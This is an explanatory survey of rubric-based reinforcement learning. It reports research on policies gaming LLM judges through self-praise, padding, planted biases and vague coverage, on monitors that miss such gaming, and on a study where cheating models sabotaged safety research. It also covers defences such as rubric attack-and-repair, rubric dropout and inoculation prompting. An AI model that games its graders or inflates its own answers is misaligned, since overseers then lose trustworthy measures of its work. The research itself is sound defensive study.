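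A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's must therefore come from how they applied the rubrics.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated what share of this new credit all three panel members rejected, which they call the *exploitation rate*:

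$$E = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria rejected by the whole panel}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If even one panel member had accepted that criterion, the rate would have been zero.

| Subject | Judge | Exploitation rate |
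|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28% throughout |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The two scores stayed close together with the strong judge. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave both larger policies better scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

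A rate of 65% means that about two thirds of the *new* credit, not of the whole score, was undeserved by the panel's standard. The rate can rise even if the policy learns no new ways to exploit the judge. The policy's answers change from one check to the next, so the judge can make new mistakes, and these make up more of the new credit once real improvements become rare. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judge's total score kept rising after the panel's had stopped.

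The panel can be wrong too. In a separate check, medical and science experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject, and the researchers compared the models' marks with theirs using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100. The strong judge scored about 80, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the panel took away may have been deserved. The weak judge was clearly worse, which fits the main result.

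### Misreading a criterion

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each, then sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented and are about a question on a sprained ankle.

| Type of mistake | Criterion | What the answer says | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
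| Accepting part of a requirement | Recommends both ice and raising the ankle | Use ice | 36.0% |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | States that the ankle may be broken if the person can't put weight on it | Go to hospital if you can't put weight on it | 34.6% |
| Accepting something vaguer or different | Recommends gentle movement within a few days | Exercise is important for recovery | 29.4% |

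All of these answers are on the right topic, and a lenient reader might accept any of them. A policy can therefore gain credit by mentioning many topics without saying anything precise about them. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and at every stage of training.

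The judges' most common mistake, at about a third of all cases, was to credit a criterion with two required parts when the answer met only one. The researchers had told the judges to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part, except for lists of examples introduced by words such as "including". That exception may have made the rule harder to apply.

The three types of error overlap. If a criterion asks for a recommendation and a reason, and the judge passes an answer that gives no reason, the judge has accepted part of a requirement but may also have inferred the reason from context. A language model sorted the errors, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that both judges failed in similar ways.

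### When more training stops helping

Gao and colleagues found that true quality typically rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Mahmoud and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they tested their medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 grading against the physicians' rubrics.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
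| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained. (The paper reports a quarter, but its published scores give 19%.) It still finished well above its starting point, unlike the most heavily optimised summaries of 2020. But the judge kept giving it higher scores, so a developer who watched only those scores would have trained for more than twice as long as was useful.

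Asking a panel of leading models to check every criterion throughout training is expensive. The researchers therefore devised a cheaper warning sign, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put a question's rubric into the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

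$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log probability per token. If an answer has an average of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the policy learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

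The rubric-prompted answers make a good target because even the untrained model wrote them well. On medical questions, it met criteria worth about 75% of the marks when it could read the rubric, compared with 25% when it couldn't. None of the training in these experiments brought its answers without the rubric close to 75%.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, which a developer could have used as a signal to stop. The judge's score offered no such signal because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

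Using the gap to decide when to stop helped only slightly. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the judge's highest score lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the panel's score, while stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13%. The gap also measures only how well the policy has learned to satisfy the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a poor rubric.

### Answers that praise themselves

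A model can also influence the judge by adding text about its own answer. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models to follow instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues report that those models produced long self-evaluations and other artifacts that fooled the judge. A model that ends its answer by claiming to have met every requirement supplies the conclusion that the judge is supposed to reach independently. *AdvancedIF* proposed adding rubric criteria to discourage such text.

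In a normal training run, it's difficult to tell which of a judge's many weaknesses a policy is using, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting one weakness at a time. In their system, CHERRL, one judge marks an answer against its rubric while another checks only for a chosen feature. The training reward is

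$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers tried four features: particular words, a rigid three-part format, a warm tone with phrases such as blessings, and self-praise. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each feature in two settings, following instructions and answering health questions, which made eight runs.

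Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. In those six, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell, and the planted feature spread through the highest-scoring answers. In the run that favoured particular words, automated reviewers later reported answers stuffed with "empower". The other two runs showed no gaming, and the researchers suspect their planted features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

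The table shows when gaming began and how each finished model did on a test related to its training (IFBench for instructions, HealthBench for health). The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was unrelated to quality, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in bad answers.

| Setting | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step when gaming began | Final test score |
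|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | | | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | | | 47.4 |
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three weaknesses in the instruction setting left it below its starting score, but in the health setting only self-praise did.

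Within each setting, gaming began earlier when the feature had a higher odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a feature often accompanies good answers, training for quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage in both settings. A developer who tested a judge with a 300-step trial would have seen no sign of it.

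Once gaming began, the feature usually became at least 40 percentage points more common over the next 100 steps. Only the three-part format spread more slowly, perhaps because it was hard for a small model to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for that format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Testing with a different judge doesn't always reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, the self-praising model from the instruction setting scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted weakness. Both scores are low and the gap may be noise, but the researchers suspect that the grader favored some of the same habits as the judge with the planted weakness.

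They also built an agent to find when gaming began, using the training logs. The agent could compare early answers with late ones and write small programs to count suspicious features, but it couldn't see the clean score or the planted bonus. Across the six runs, its best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, mostly in the format run, where the change was gradual. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time found nothing in three of the six runs, even when it also had the scores. A single reassuring closing sentence looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of later answers that end the same way. The main comparison covers only runs with gaming, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

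Planted weaknesses are simpler than natural ones. The bonus was large, the same for every question, and tied to a feature the researchers could count. The "clean" judge was also a language model with its own weaknesses. The experiments are good evidence that a policy will learn to exploit a consistent bias in its judge, but their timings won't apply directly to other training runs.

### When the rubric leaves something out

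A strong judge can apply a rubric well and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original Qwen2.5 with the version trained on medical questions using the strong judge. When the panel members had the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also scored both versions from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

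| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. To find out why, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based ones carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. This table shows how often the answers met each kind of criterion before and after training:

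| What the criterion asks for | Type | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style, such as plain language | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding something in particular | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
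| No false statements | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers improved the most, perhaps because the same sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Together, the gains on presence-based criteria raised the average score by about 13 points out of 100. The original model earned only about 4.4 points from absence-based criteria, so its score would still have risen by about 9 points if training had made it fail all of them.

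Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics become lopsided because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had the same difficulty, suspecting that the pitfalls a model wrote for their rubrics were too vague to help.

However, the graders without a rubric also had a written definition of a good answer. They had instructions to score conciseness and relevance, both of which count against padding, and to rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares two written definitions, one that mostly rewards coverage and one that explicitly penalizes long, careless answers. The researchers didn't ask patients which they preferred, but most would probably choose the second.

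The drop in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers, because the score depends on the *number* of false claims, not their share. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and an answer with three or four gets a 3. If 10% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains one mistake and an answer with 40 contains four, so the longer answer scores two points lower although its claims are just as reliable. In the researchers' own analysis, answers that met more presence-based criteria during training tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed. Extra false claims can still harm someone who acts on one of them.

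Using a stronger judge also reduced the loss in overall quality. Graders without a rubric rated overall quality 2.26 points lower in medicine and 1.65 points lower in science after training with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 points lower after training with the strong judge. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

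Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where 76.1% of the rubric weight is presence-based and 22.5% absence-based. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, and graders with and without the rubrics picked the same winner 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the original rubrics. They say the smaller effects fit HealthBench's better balance. That balance could explain why the graders agreed more often, but not why quality fell less, because the model had trained on the original, less balanced rubrics in both cases.

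The link between presence-based criteria and worse answers is therefore a correlation. The researchers did each run only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between repeated runs. To test the explanation, they would have to train otherwise identical models on the same questions while changing the weight of the absence-based criteria. They list this experiment among their next steps.

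## What keeps a definition sound under training?

A stronger judge catches more answers that only seem to meet a criterion, and developers can use the self-internalization gap to decide roughly when to stop training. Neither helps if the rubric leaves something out. A pilot with a few raters, like the one Stiennon and colleagues ran for their 1-to-7 scales, can reveal confusing wording but not what a policy will write after hundreds of training steps that reward high scores.

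Developers can repair a definition before training, revise it while the policy trains, or leave it alone and change the policy's instructions. Whichever they choose, they need a test that doesn't depend on the definition used in training, because training on a definition will probably raise scores under it whether or not the answers improve.

### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for bad answers that a rubric would accept. In one example, the question is about the capital of France and the rubric checks only the name of the city. An answer that names Paris but puts it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

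Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the question alone, then repeats five steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
2. The training judge marks the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the marks, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
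4. A repairer edits the rubric to catch the flaw.
5. The training judge marks the bad answer again, and a reviewer checks the edited criteria. The system keeps the edit only if the answer now loses marks and the other valid criteria have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted edit.

The researchers measured the rubrics' quality with nine sets of paired answers. In each pair, one answer was already known to be better, and a good rubric should score it higher. The researchers also tested weaker versions of the attack.

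| How the model made the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the question alone | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible flaws but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes a passing answer with no deliberate flaw | 72.8% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric helped much less than making it produce a bad answer that passed the rubric. On one set of difficult chat questions, criticism alone lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%. The researchers suspect that some repairs addressed unconfirmed flaws and so penalised good answers.

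The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer. On JudgeBench, one of the three sources of answer pairs, the average rubric grew from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, while accuracy rose by 11.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote and repaired these rubrics, as in the main results. With GLM-5.1, whose first drafts were much better, accuracy on the same test rose by only 0.9 points.

The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user questions and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. These are average scores across five qualities:

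| Policy | Before training | Rubrics from the question alone | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 25.2 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.9 |

The gains on HealthBench are modest, but the test is fairly independent. Physicians wrote its criteria, which weren't used to build the rubrics or train on them. But the grader, GPT-4.1, is closely related to the GPT-4.1-mini judge that supplied the rewards, so both may score the same flaws too generously. HealthBench's criteria also mostly check whether an answer includes something, which makes it a poor test for padding. RubricArmor did best on separate comparisons that corrected for length or style, which is somewhat reassuring.

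The repair process is less independent, because a single model played the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model wrongly treats reheating as a way to make old rice safe, it will miss the error in all four roles. The researchers acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. The process also takes many model calls per question, although the developer pays for them only once.

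### Questions that the evidence can't answer

A rubric can also reward a bad answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that each call for a firm conclusion the supplied documents can't support, so a good answer has to explain that problem.

One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer that followed this reasoning scored 100 out of 100, while one explaining that the documents gave no basis for a probability scored 36.

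In the full test, a model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without any hint that the task is impossible. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. A judge then scores this answer and a prepared, well-supported one. A verifier checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, which lists the claims the evidence does and doesn't allow. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the prepared one.

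Rubrics from eleven models failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks and on 36% to 98% of 45 harder tasks. The researchers chose those 45 because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, so the high rates are weak evidence of how often rubrics fail on ordinary tasks.

Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of evidence reduced failures on the 45 hard tasks but didn't eliminate them. The failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet's drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether the instruction also made rubrics reward refusals on questions that had an answer.

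Luck also played a large part. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and in 27 of the 45 tasks, some rubrics failed and others didn't. A developer could therefore generate several rubrics for a question, attack each one and discard those that fail.

Rubrics written to match the certificates never failed on the hard tasks. Because the verifier used the same certificates, this shows that a judge can apply a definition that rules out the unsupported answer, but not that the certificates are right. The researchers had to repair at least one. In a task about vitamin D, the certificate originally accepted the confident answer "No, it does not reduce mortality", although the evidence was too weak to settle the question.

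The failure rate also depends heavily on the verifier, the model that checks answers for violations. Qin and colleagues changed only the verifier and kept 45 rubrics, the attackers' answers and the judge's scores fixed. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two verifiers flagged all 15 answers that Opus flagged, and many more. Nobody has established which verifier is most accurate, so the benchmark is better for finding bad rubrics than for estimating how common they are.

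### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can reject every bad answer and still give the same score to a competent answer and an outstanding one. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that mistakes in scoring the best answers matter most, because training concentrates on answers with high rewards.

Their argument starts from the ideal policy described earlier, which multiplies each original answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose both true quality and reward rank the starting model's answers evenly from 0 to 1. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with reward $u$, the ideal policy's average quality is

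$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, about 63% of the policy's answers come from the top tenth by reward. The following results are a new calculation from this formula:

| How the reward ranks the original answers | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.90 |
| Bottom half in reverse order, top half correctly | 0.90 |
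| Top half in reverse order, bottom half correctly | 0.60 |

Reversing the ranking of the bottom half of answers makes almost no difference because the trained policy rarely gives those answers. The same mistake in the top half removes most of the improvement over the starting average of 0.5.

The formula assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal rewards. A judge that rewards self-praise breaks this assumption, because it gives two equally bad answers different rewards if only one contains self-praise. The argument is a reason to pay attention to the top of the scale, but it doesn't cover every kind of proxy gaming.

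To make rubrics better at distinguishing between strong answers, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from models stronger than the one they wanted to train. They scored these answers with the current rubric, took the best two and had GPT-4.1 add or refine criteria to capture the difference. They then repeated the process with the new rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers tied even though only one mentioned urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 broke the tie by adding a criterion that required this imaging.

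An 8-billion-parameter model was trained with each kind of rubric. The win rates are against a more capable version of the same model. The benchmarks are HealthBench for health and PRBench for finance.

| Rubric | Health: win rate | Health: benchmark | Finance: win rate | Finance: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
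| Refined on one pair of very good answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Refined on four varied pairs of very good answers | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The researchers did this on purpose, to study how well a rubric captures one judge's preferences without a second judge who might disagree. The win rates therefore can't show whether those preferences are good. The benchmark scores also improved, and they are better evidence because experts wrote the criteria.

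The refined rubrics were still imperfect. When both answers came from the stronger model, the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and the rubrics refined on four varied pairs matched it 47.9% of the time. A tie counted as a mistake, so 50% isn't the chance level. During longer training runs, quality still fell eventually, but later than with the simpler rubrics.

This method could also make rubrics more lopsided, with more criteria that check whether an answer includes something than criteria that penalize mistakes. The imaging criterion is of the first kind, and comparisons between very good answers led to new penalties less often than comparisons between weaker ones, because excellent answers contain few serious mistakes to penalize. RubricArmor's deliberately bad answers should help with this. RubricArmor was also more accurate than this method on the nine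 sets of answer pairs, at 77.1% against 74.0%.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

People who write a rubric before training have to guess what the policy will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training, based on the policy's latest answers.

At each step, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. Another model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After duplicates are removed, this adds about eight criteria to the question's human-written rubric.

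Suppose a model is asked how to test for carbon dioxide, and the original rubric gives full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. Both get full marks, but comparing the two answers can reveal the difference in quality.

The choice of control affects which problems a comparison can find. If the policy's answers have included self-praise for 50 training steps, the previous step's answers probably include it too, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem. Comparing them with the original model's answers would make it obvious. In practice, though, the two controls worked about equally well.

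Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, the error in the direction of training is at most

$$C \times (\text{total weight of the missing criteria})$$

where $C$ depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, adding the first halves this limit from 6$C$ to 3$C$. But the result assumes that the existing criteria are correct and the new ones belong in the true reward. It gives no protection if the model that compares the answers invents a bad criterion.

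The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model and report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. They evaluated it on new questions, using a judge from a different company and human-written rubrics that included none of the criteria added during training. This is a reasonably independent test of the added criteria, but it would miss a problem that all the human-written rubrics overlook, so the researchers also used public benchmarks. The method requires extra model calls for every question at every training step.

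DR Tulu, the research model whose citation reward appeared earlier, also used changing rubrics. Shao and colleagues first searched the web for each question and had GPT-4.1 write initial criteria from what they found. During training, GPT-4.1 read several of the policy's answers along with their search results, then wrote positive criteria to reward useful information or strengths that the rubric had missed, and negative criteria to penalise bad behaviour, such as copying from sources.

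To keep the rubric from growing forever, the software removed criteria that gave every answer the same score. It ranked the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and kept only the highest. Here is an invented example with four answers:

| Criterion | Scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the results of a clinical trial | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| Explains the side effects | 1, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.22 |
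| Doesn't copy long passages from sources | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The software would remove the rule against copying, even though every answer breaks it. This would have no immediate effect on training, which rewards only differences between answers to the same question. But a later answer that didn't copy would get no credit for that unless GPT-4.1 wrote the rule again. The same would apply if copying disappeared for a while and then came back.

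Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. People wrote or checked the criteria for those benchmarks, so the scores don't depend on the rubrics that changed during training. However, the comparison only covers the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from changing the rubrics rather than from using rubrics at all. The final run took 27,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips.

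### Penalties for known tricks

It takes less work to write a fixed list of penalties for tricks that developers have already seen and add it to every rubric. *AdvancedIF* did this for self-praise and similar text, and length penalties follow the same idea.

Such penalties probably don't generalise far. A rule against self-praise gives a judge no reason to mark down an answer that overuses "empower", a habit that emerged in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. A policy might also replace "this answer meets every requirement" with a subtler closing sentence that has the same effect on the judge. Rezaei and colleagues argue that fixed checklists of general qualities, such as truthfulness and relevance, don't prevent subtler errors either.

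*ImpossibleRubrics* supports the same conclusion, since many rubrics still failed after the researchers added a general instruction about evidence. A broad rule works only if a model recognises each case where it applies.

A developer could test generalisation directly by penalising some tricks and measuring whether others also become less common. Checking only the penalised tricks would show whether the policy had learned to avoid them, but not whether it had switched to others.

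### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric's wording unchanged but, at each training step, uses only a random subset of the criteria for each question. All answers to a question are scored on the same subset. Otherwise, a poor answer could beat a good one by being scored on easier criteria.

Ignoring a random half of the criteria halves the average credit for both tricks and good content, but credit that depends on one criterion becomes less reliable than credit spread across several. Suppose one answer beats the average through a single trick worth 4 points, and another does so by meeting four useful criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both have an average advantage of 2 points. But the trick earns nothing half the time, while the other answer earns nothing only one time in 16. The researchers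 suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they treat this as an intuition and not an established explanation.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the current policy on different questions with different rubrics, using both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much per token.

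Without dropout, the medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. A constant upward bias in the training judge would explain its higher scores, but not why they rose while the stronger judge's scores fell.

The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models. "Wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

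| Training | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical, about half the criteria | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about half the criteria | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly limited the damage from training for too long and had little effect on the best score. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have produced a better model than the average dropout model from the later steps. But finding that peak would require a stronger judge or another warning sign, while dropout requires no extra judging. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it.

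Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, so a trick can still earn credit when one version is dropped. If two criteria both reward clear headings, dropping each with a 50% chance removes both only 25% of the time. When the researchers grouped similar criteria and dropped each group together, later scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than when they dropped criteria separately.

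Dropping 60% of the rubric's criteria made the medical model slightly worse, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Giving more weight to criteria that separate the current answers did worse still, at 27.0%. The researchers suggest that this weighting concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to game. DR Tulu also favours criteria that separate answers, but it keeps adding new ones, so the result may not apply there.

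Most of these results come from single training runs, and the one setup that was repeated gave inconsistent results. Dropping half the criteria for the 4-billion-parameter medical model gave a later average of 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but the smaller medical gains could easily be noise.

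The test is more independent than most, since it changes the questions, the rubrics and the judge. But it still measures only whether answers meet listed criteria, so it could miss a decline like the one Mahmoud and colleagues' graders noticed only when they judged without the rubrics.

### Permitting the behaviour in the prompt

The remaining approach leaves the flawed reward in place and changes what the policy learns from it. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer explicitly requests or permits the unwanted behaviour in the training instructions, then leaves those instructions out when people use the model.

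Suppose a reward gives full marks to any program that passes three known tests. A policy can succeed by writing a program that recognises those tests and fails on everything else. If its instructions ask for a program that works, training rewards the policy for disobeying them. The same program follows the instructions if they ask only for one that passes the three tests. Wording the instructions this way is meant to teach the policy to cheat when asked, rather than in general.

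Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025. In one, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained models to imitate flawed examples, including programs written only to pass the given tests. In four settings, requesting the flaw during training made models less likely to show it later, without much loss of the intended skills. Instructions that were better at producing the flaw before training were also better at reducing it afterwards.

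Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested whether the effect was selective. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying it always spoke Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so there was less pressure during training to change the model's general behaviour.

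Those experiments used imitation, but Anthropic later tried the method with reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. Learning to cheat made it more likely to misbehave elsewhere, including by sabotaging safety research. A one-line change telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%.

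The tests of wider misbehaviour were separate from the programming reward, so their results are good evidence that the instruction changed what the model learned. But the model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks. Inoculation made the cheating less harmful elsewhere without making the reward a more accurate test of whether a program works.

The method also requires a developer to know which behaviour to permit. She can write an instruction that describes a program written only to pass the tests, but it is much harder to describe a gap in a medical rubric that she hasn't noticed. And if the model learns to cheat only when it has permission, a user who gives similar permission, perhaps unintentionally, may cause it to cheat again.
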